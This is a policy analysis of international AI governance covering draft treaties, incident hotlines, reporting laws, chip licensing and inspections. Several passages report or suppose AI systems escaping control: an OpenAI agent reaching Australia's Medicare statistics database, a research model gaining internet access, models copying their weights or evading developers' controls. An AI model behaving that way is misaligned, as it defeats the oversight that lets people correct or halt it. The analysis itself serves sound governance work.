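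The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. If there were credible evidence of a dangerous project, any member state could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, before the Council reviewed them. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough to persuade states to wait for a ruling. But to restrain the two countries most able to build a forbidden system, the draft relies on the same threat of sabotage as Hendrycks and colleagues do, with the same risk of nuclear escalation.

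A great power might also stop cheating because it wants the agreement to continue. The Soviet Union gave up its radar because it wanted another treaty, but that took six years. To stop a violation within weeks, the United States and China would probably need to give each other some physical control beforehand. Scher and colleagues mention devices that would let either country permanently shut off the other's chip clusters, and moving important data centres to third countries. Neither would require a judge, but both governments would have to accept them while they still trusted the agreement, and believe that the other side couldn't use them for blackmail. Nothing either government said about AI in 2026 suggests that it would agree.

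## Who responds when a dangerous AI incident crosses borders?

When an AI system does damage abroad, the affected countries may have to act before anyone knows whether its developer broke a rule. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's database of Medicare statistics in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, and the Australian public learned of it about three months later. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

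A dangerous AI incident that crosses borders creates four tasks. Notification means telling the governments whose people or systems are at risk. Assistance means lending them experts, equipment or information. Containment means stopping the system and limiting the damage, and investigation means finding out what happened and why.

### Telling other governments

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The next year the two governments set up a hotline, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. Their memorandum specified the cable route, the machines at each end and the language of the messages, and operators tested the line every hour.

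The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft to help it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to stop American and Soviet warships from harassing each other, which had sometimes led to collisions. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers. They sent complaints through their naval attachés, and senior officers met once a year to review them in private. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without clashing. The American navy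 secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that incidents had become far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement involved no central institution, but both sides could suffer from a misunderstanding and knew whom to contact.

Accidents that may affect many countries are harder to handle this way. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for nearly three days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments including the Soviet one adopted a convention on early notification, which requires a state to immediately tell the countries that a nuclear accident could affect, either directly or through the IAEA, which passes the information on. As with inspections, a common centre saves effort, since 20 governments would need 190 lines to reach one another directly but only 20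 to reach the centre.

The IAEA can pass on only the information it receives. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it relayed Japanese reports to other members, many of whom found them slow and incomplete. Its director general flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for better information.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has more authority. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must report an outbreak that might be an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO's director-general then decides, with advice from an expert committee, whether to declare an emergency. The WHO may also use unofficial reports and ask the country's government to confirm them, a power that its members added after China concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002–03.

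Covid-19 tested the WHO's powers to question a government about an outbreak and to declare an emergency. WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China about it. The director-general declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after the WHO's expert advisers had failed to agree on one. Many governments still did little until March. The WHO could make a concealed outbreak harder to ignore, but its declaration took a month and didn't compel anyone to act. A similar procedure for AI might help countries without their own experts, as long as a government with urgent information could warn others without waiting for a declaration.

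### Helping, containing and investigating

Governments adopted a second convention in 1986, on assistance after nuclear accidents. A country in trouble can ask the IAEA for help, and the agency finds out which members have the right people and equipment. The convention had an early test in 1987, when scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread radioactive caesium through several neighbourhoods. Four people died. Brazil asked for help, and several countries sent specialists and equipment.

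In an AI incident, the most useful help would often have to come from the developer, which has the logs and knows how its model behaves. An international body could keep a list of evaluators willing to travel, but it couldn't replace the developer.

Containing an incident depends on whoever controls the machines. Most countries have a computer emergency response team that helps organisations recover from cyberattacks and shares warnings with similar teams abroad. More than 700 teams belong to a worldwide association called FIRST, which has no power over them.

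In April 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. The Estonian team contacted counterparts in several countries, who got network operators to block some of the traffic closer to its source. The attacks faded within about three weeks.

Estonia had much less success with the investigation. Its prosecutors asked Russia, under a legal assistance treaty, to help trace the attackers, and Russia refused. The IAEA couldn't solve this kind of problem either. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive isotope, ruthenium-106, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that its plant was responsible. The IAEA collected measurements from its members but had no right to inspect the plant.

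Under international aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered and built it may send their own investigators. A similar rule for AI could give the country that suffered the harm a right to the developer's logs, which would have helped Australia after the Medicare incident. National investigators could use this right without an international investigating body, although a country that refused Estonia's request would probably refuse a request for logs too.

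### The American–Chinese channel

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At those talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel for communicating about AI incidents. President Trump and President Xi agreed to one during Xi's visit to Washington later that week, and the two governments published separate texts on 25 and 26 September.

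ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Each text mentions the channel in only one sentence. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in" November. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

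Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An AI system that has escaped its developer seems an obvious case, but CNN had just reported a different kind of danger, which the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan retold in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). That spring, an American military analyst's chatbot had reportedly wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. American aircraft had taken off to support a boarding operation before a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Beijing said it wasn't aware of the matter. In a case like this, a quick call might prevent a fight at sea, even though no model has escaped.

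Wang also noted that the two sides hadn't settled who would judge whether a threat was serious, and that China hadn't said which office would answer. American officials have had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts before. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to the American defense secretary.

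US and Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and left the details for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* from 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. Those details included what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. The last item suggests that some people in Beijing wanted more than a hotline.

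Bessent described a somewhat different agenda on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later the governments still hadn't announced when the dialogue would take place, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

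It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, still described it as scheduled for that month in an opinion piece for the Chinese news site Caixin. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). After the trip, Bessent said one of its main achievements was the leaders' agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

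Abiri called the channel a good first step but noted that notification helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to then discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### Duties to report

A government can't warn others about an incident that its own companies have kept from it. The European Union and two American states have tried to prevent this by law.

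| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
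| New York, from January 2027 | Broadly the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU's voluntary code, which most leading developers have signed, sets its shortest reporting deadline, two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights to another computer.

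These laws mostly concern harm that has already occurred, so they leave out most near misses, such as a model that escapes and is caught before it hurts anyone. Engineers in other dangerous industries learn a great deal from near misses. California's rule on deception is an exception, but it applies only if the model tries to get round its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

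None of the three laws requires a developer to report an incident to a foreign government. A report from a company in San Francisco would go to a state emergency office in Sacramento. To reach the Australian or Chinese government, it would have to pass through the US federal government, which has no comparable reporting law for AI developers.

### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It restarted on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The company had announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August, Axios reported.

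OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to tell anybody. Its account mentions no death, injury or damage of the kind that the European law covers. In California, the duty would depend on whether the model had deceived its developer, which OpenAI was in the best position to know. No law required the company to inform China. The White House published its agreement on the incident channel on the sixth day of the pause, so the channel had been agreed but wasn't yet operating. If the model had reached a computer abroad, the owner of that computer might have been the first outsider to find out.

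OpenAI ordered the halt itself, and few others could have done so. The companies that house its chips could have cut them off. The American government's export control order to Anthropic in June had shown that it could make a developer switch off released models quickly, but no federal law clearly allowed an agency to stop a training run because it was dangerous. California could seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its law. The EU could keep a model off the European market, but that has little effect on a model that OpenAI hasn't released. No international body had any authority over the run.

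A foreign inspectorate that could order a halt would still have had to send the order to somebody at OpenAI. The company says its new central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An outsider's order could have mattered most if the company had wanted to continue, for instance because a rival was close behind. The American government could address that case by giving a domestic regulator the power to stop a run. Other countries would then depend on the regulator's willingness to use that power against a leading American company.

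The published account of the incident, including the word "limited", also comes from OpenAI. Foreign governments had no right to examine the logs to check this account.

### When an incident reveals a violation

The record mostly supports the common expectation that incident response suits decentralised arrangements better than any other part of limiting catastrophic AI risk. The people closest to the machines have the knowledge and the controls, and they need to act within minutes or hours. Governments also have more in common after an accident than in a dispute over a compute cap. If a runaway system launched a cyberattack, both Washington and Beijing would want to know that the other's army was not responsible. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking, like the one admirals developed under the Incidents at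 Sea Agreement without an institution. A common centre becomes useful when many countries need the same warning, but it needs a duty officer and a good list of contacts more than inspectors.

This assumes that a government wants to report an incident. Under a compute cap, reporting that an AI had escaped from a forbidden training run would also reveal the run. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site on the White Sea killed at least five people, and American officials believed that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile. Several Russian stations in the global network that detects nuclear tests then stopped sending data. Russia replied that sending it was voluntary.

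Suppose, with invented numbers, that other governments would impose a penalty of 10 on a state if they learned of its forbidden run, and that foreign help with the accident is worth 2. Reporting the accident gives the state 2 − 10 = −8. Hiding it, with a 30 percent chance of discovery, gives an expected −3, so the state stays silent. An extra penalty for concealment would have to be about 17 to make reporting as attractive. If governments instead halved the penalty for a state that came forward, reporting would be worth 2 − 5 = −3, the same as hiding. But a state that expected leniency would also have less reason to avoid a forbidden run.

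American aviation has reduced this problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days, but not for deliberate violations or crimes. This works partly because NASA cannot punish anyone. An AI agreement could likewise keep its incident centre separate from whoever judges violations of the cap, and promise leniency only for accidents in permitted projects.

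States can also suffer for honest reports even when they have done nothing wrong. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government reported it within days. Dozens of countries then banned flights from southern Africa. If a country reported a runaway AI system, foreign customers might similarly cut off its cloud companies. Governments would therefore need to agree beforehand on which precautions were reasonable.

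Victims can make an accident harder to hide, because an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves evidence there. If national emergency teams pooled this evidence, they could raise the chance of discovery in the example above. At an 80 percent chance, hiding the accident would be worth −8, the same as reporting it with no leniency.

They could do nothing about an accident that stayed inside a secret data centre. If a model tried to escape from a forbidden project and failed, the attempt would be a valuable warning to everyone, but the government running the project would have strong reason to hide it. Only inspectors, intelligence agencies or a whistleblower could reveal it.

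## What do current proposals centralise, and what do they leave to states?

Detailed proposals for limiting dangerous AI differ in how they divide the work between an international body and governments. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked to the history of other international institutions for guidance on this choice, treating centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization dominates trade policy, while hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment.

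### Lessons from trade and the environment

A strong argument for a central body is the political power it can have. The WTO's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Without a strong centre, treaties can work against each other. Members of the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and did not agree to phase those down until 2016. A single body is also cheaper to run, and its meetings are cheaper to attend. Poor countries can't send delegates to dozens of meetings, and several AI organisations would compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

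Central bodies take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38 percent. Cihon and colleagues note that talks on new technologies go slowly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest or know much more, and both are true of AI.

A central body may also adapt badly. Lobbyists would have only one institution to win over, although a fragmented system also favours powerful states and companies, which can afford to send people to every meeting. If a prominent AI organisation failed publicly, it could discredit better proposals, and a weak one that survived could block them. Governments can reduce these risks by making rules expire or requiring regular renegotiation.

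Strict rules are hard to combine with wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. Smaller agreements can attract governments that would refuse a single comprehensive agreement, but governments can move an issue to whichever forum suits them. Rich countries moved the dispute over intellectual property out of a UN trade body, where poorer countries had raised it, and eventually into the WTO. Campaigners against landmines also changed forums to get a ban, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

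Cihon and colleagues conclude that an institution's details matter more than whether it is central, and that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They mention computing hardware as one possible scope for a central body. An inspectorate that only counted chips could start with the few countries that have many of them, but it would still have to persuade those countries to accept strict rules.

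### A treaty with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues start with strict rules and two powerful members, the United States and China, and expect other countries to join later. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP to retrain existing models. The ban would be severe, because 50 to 100 models already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

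Within 120 days, members would have to move every linked group of more than 16 chips of the 2022 generation into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update a register of chip locations and serial numbers at least every 90 days, and would need approval to move chips. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP but two years to perform 10^24, so a single small cluster left outside the system could do little harm at first.

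This margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which 16 chips could do in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and limits larger runs to an approved list of methods. Governments would use interviews and whistleblowers to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged how hard it is to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

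A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the register, the list of methods and the inspections, and propose changes to technical definitions. The draft already includes a rule for counting operations. Developers would count the operations they performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so they could not halve their total by using 8-bit numbers.

The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would appoint the technical body's director-general, pay for the organisation and be able to veto its decisions. A run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Members would impose any sanctions themselves.

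Scher and colleagues say their proposed treaty centralises only the functions that need it, such as setting and clarifying the limits. It lets the United States and China verify compliance separately because each needs assurance it can trust and wants to keep its own intelligence work. They also want changes to require agreement from only a few parties, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The treaty needs both countries because, by their estimates, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. They estimate that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

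The arrangement would give the United States and China power over everyone else's research. A Brazilian university with 16 chips could pass the lower threshold after about a week. To do so lawfully, it would have to show the technical body its code and training data, and the body would share information about the run with Washington and Beijing. Either government could refuse permission, and Brazil, which would have no seat on the Council, could not appeal to it. The Council could admit more members only if both founders agreed. Each founder needs a say over inspections on its own territory because the treaty would fail without China or the United States, but that doesn't explain why each should also have a veto over training in Brazil.

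The approvals might also overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose 1 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were used for runs just large enough to need approval, each using 16 chips for a week. Inspectors would have to approve about 12,600 runs a week and check that each used only permitted methods. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, which would reduce this workload.

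The technical body would also depend on both governments staying committed. They would appoint its director-general by consensus for a four-year term, so either could later leave the post empty, much as the United States left the WTO's appeals body without judges. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China would not accept as a member state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections through a side agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

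### Who holds the keys to the chips?

Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely more on the renewable chip licences described earlier, each valid for a certain number of operations. A body modelled on the IAEA or the OPCW would collect declarations from chip and equipment makers and coordinate inspections of them. An international body, or a group of trusted governments, would certify the chips and approve changes to their built-in software. Licences could work even in a data centre disconnected from the internet, because an official could deliver the renewal on a disk.

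Even if each chip is capped, a developer can carry out a larger training run by using more chips. Suppose each licence allows 10^21 operations, which a 2022-generation chip would use up in about 29 days at 40 percent of full speed. Ten thousand of these chips, each within its licence, could together perform 10^25 FLOP. To prevent that, whoever renews the licences has to know which chips are working together, so even this design needs a shared register. Limiting the links between chips might not help for long, since Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at DeepMind have trained large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required.

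Current licensing proposals leave open whether a national regulator or a treaty body should issue licences, which determines who could shut down a country's AI industry. If each country's own regulator issued them, a cheating government could renew its own licences. If only the United States and China controlled licences and both had to approve renewals, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. If one approval were enough, either could license its own forbidden training run.

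More keyholders would reduce this problem. Suppose five governments each hold part of the key and any three can renew a licence. One government could no longer license itself or block a rival, although any three acting together could do either. This is a good reason to give other countries a real role in the licensing body. But Washington and Beijing would still have to trust a group of outsiders not to turn off their chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that the political will for such a system exists. They estimate that licences in today's chips could be ready within a year but would be vulnerable to well-funded attackers, and that tamper-proof versions need several years of research.

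### A monitoring network with inspectors behind it

For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an organisation like the OPCW, with a Global AI Monitoring Network as its first line of defence. The network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing patterns, as well as readings that data centres supplied voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member requested an inspection.

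The proposal calls for continuous monitoring because existing inspectorates have relied on it far more than states that inspect each other have. Inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, much faster than chemical weapons do. The proposal would also ban interference with national technical means of verification, such as satellites. All ten such bans in the Uppsala data are in bilateral treaties, so a multilateral ban would be new. Even under this centralised design, much of the information would come from governments and companies that could withhold it.

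A chemist can test for sarin, but chips that train medical models can also train cyberweapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous. That judgement would leave more room for dispute than a chip count, and the sketch doesn't specify who would rule on a disputed case or penalise a violator.

The network's files would also be sensitive, because a record of the world's large data centres and their power supplies would help anyone planning to hack or bomb them. Iran's objections to IAEA inspections after the attacks on its nuclear sites suggest that some governments would take this risk seriously.

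### Networks that can stop a developer

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would subject AI development above a compute threshold to rigorous oversight, including audits of developers' models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

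The existing network of institutes has no power to pause AI developers, and several of its members lack that power even in their own countries. If each institute could pause only its own country's developers, the American institute would decide whether to pause OpenAI. If the network could overrule the American institute, it would need voting rules, shared evidence and a treaty that obliged members to carry out its orders. The network would then have the powers of a central authority.

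In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) begins with national regulators, who could assess risks, approve projects in advance and require reports on data centre use. An International AI Agency could bring national rules into line and monitor them, much as in the certification scheme described earlier. Belfield also considers a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. If that partnership developed frontier AI and its members dominated the agency, China would have little reason to regard the agency as neutral.

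| Proposal | Who declares | Who inspects | Who judges | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Member states | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | The Executive Council, by consensus | Member states |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip and equipment makers | A body like the IAEA or OPCW | A national regulator or treaty body that renews licences | Automatic shutdown, then fines and seizures |
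| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Governments and companies, through a monitoring network | A new international inspectorate | Not specified | Not specified |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Developers above a compute threshold | Auditors overseen by national institutes | The network of institutes | The network, by pausing development |
| Belfield | Developers and data centres | National regulators, monitored by an international agency | National regulators | National regulators |

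Two of these designs could physically stop a training run in the United States or China without that government's help. Licences could do so if the country's data centres were full of chips that needed a licence to run. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, other members could disable the violator's chips or attack its data centres, at the risk of war. A pause ordered by a network would depend on the country's own government, which might be backing the run.

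### Agreements that rely on audits

Law professors Martin and Kelly doubt that the United States and China need to be forced into restraint. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they claim that restraint is the rational choice for each country. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they propose constraints on frontier development that others could verify and independently audit.

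If each country does best when both show restraint, the two are in a stag hunt. Reassurance then matters more than punishment, and good audits could provide much of that reassurance. But in the earlier example, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent would still be tempted to cheat, and an auditor's report would deter it only if someone acted on it. Both countries would also have to accept the auditors, so they would need to accredit them jointly or ask somebody else to.

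Shih and colleagues also concentrate on how to check commitments. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The methods covered earlier fit roughly into these groups, with inspections and interviews under oversight, reruns of training under proof, and location checks or network monitors under infrastructure. Combining the approaches would let inspectors start work while engineers were still testing devices that might later replace some inspections.

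Each method needs a commitment that someone can check, such as "no training run above 10^26 FLOP" rather than "responsible development". Shih and colleagues also want the two countries to do joint research on verification that both can trust. That wouldn't require an international organisation, but engineers from both sides would have to agree on test methods and examine the same devices. A small joint technical group could do this without the power to judge violations. Neither verification nor joint research would give anyone the power to stop a country caught breaking its commitment.

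### What inspectors could learn, and what they could do

The risk of leaking secrets is a serious objection to strong inspections. Scher and colleagues would supervise and log access to training data and forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but inspectors would still remember what they read. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about 7.2. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and an inspector could leak a comparable idea from memory.

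Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. This is plausible for declared sites, where a device or a neutral data centre could report only whether the operator was complying, but less plausible for undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues list the difficulty of verifying negative claims among the main challenges. To help show that a state has no hidden project, inspectors may have to enter a military building without such devices, and they will see whatever is inside. Privacy tools could therefore make routine inspections much easier to accept but do little for challenge inspections.

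Governments could also misuse the powers that verification gives them. Scher and colleagues accept that centralising data centres, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that an uncontrolled race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

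That comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others will see a definite increase in surveillance in return for protection against an uncertain danger. Governments could also abuse some of these powers more easily than others. Counting chips requires little information about individuals, but tracking researchers and questioning them about their work could become a tool of political control. Dropping the research restrictions would protect researchers, but better methods would then weaken the cap much faster.

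### What governments might accept first

Some American critics reject any enforceable limit. The R Street Institute warns that if the United States restricted its own companies, other countries could use the time to catch up with or overtake it. NIPP (2026) complains more broadly that recent American strategy documents pay too little attention to China's ambition to change the international order. A treaty that let each country inspect the other could ease this distrust, because the United States wouldn't have to rely on China's word. But Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, which inspections could not prevent.

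Attitudes towards central control have also changed quickly. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes American opposition and Chinese support at the Security Council in 2025 as a reversal of their positions two years earlier. An agreement would survive another reversal more easily if its parts could operate separately. Even *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft of a ban on superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, came with the expectation that separate agreements would cover different parts, as they do for nuclear weapons.

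The Asia Society expects the United States and China to spend at least one to two years building a layered arrangement, in which expert bodies compare evaluations under the supervision of diplomats and security officials. Scher and colleagues would build up to their treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. Both plans could begin with exchanges between technical experts, but the treaty plan would eventually require the United States and China to open their data centres to each other's inspectors. Neither had publicly offered to do this by early December 2026.
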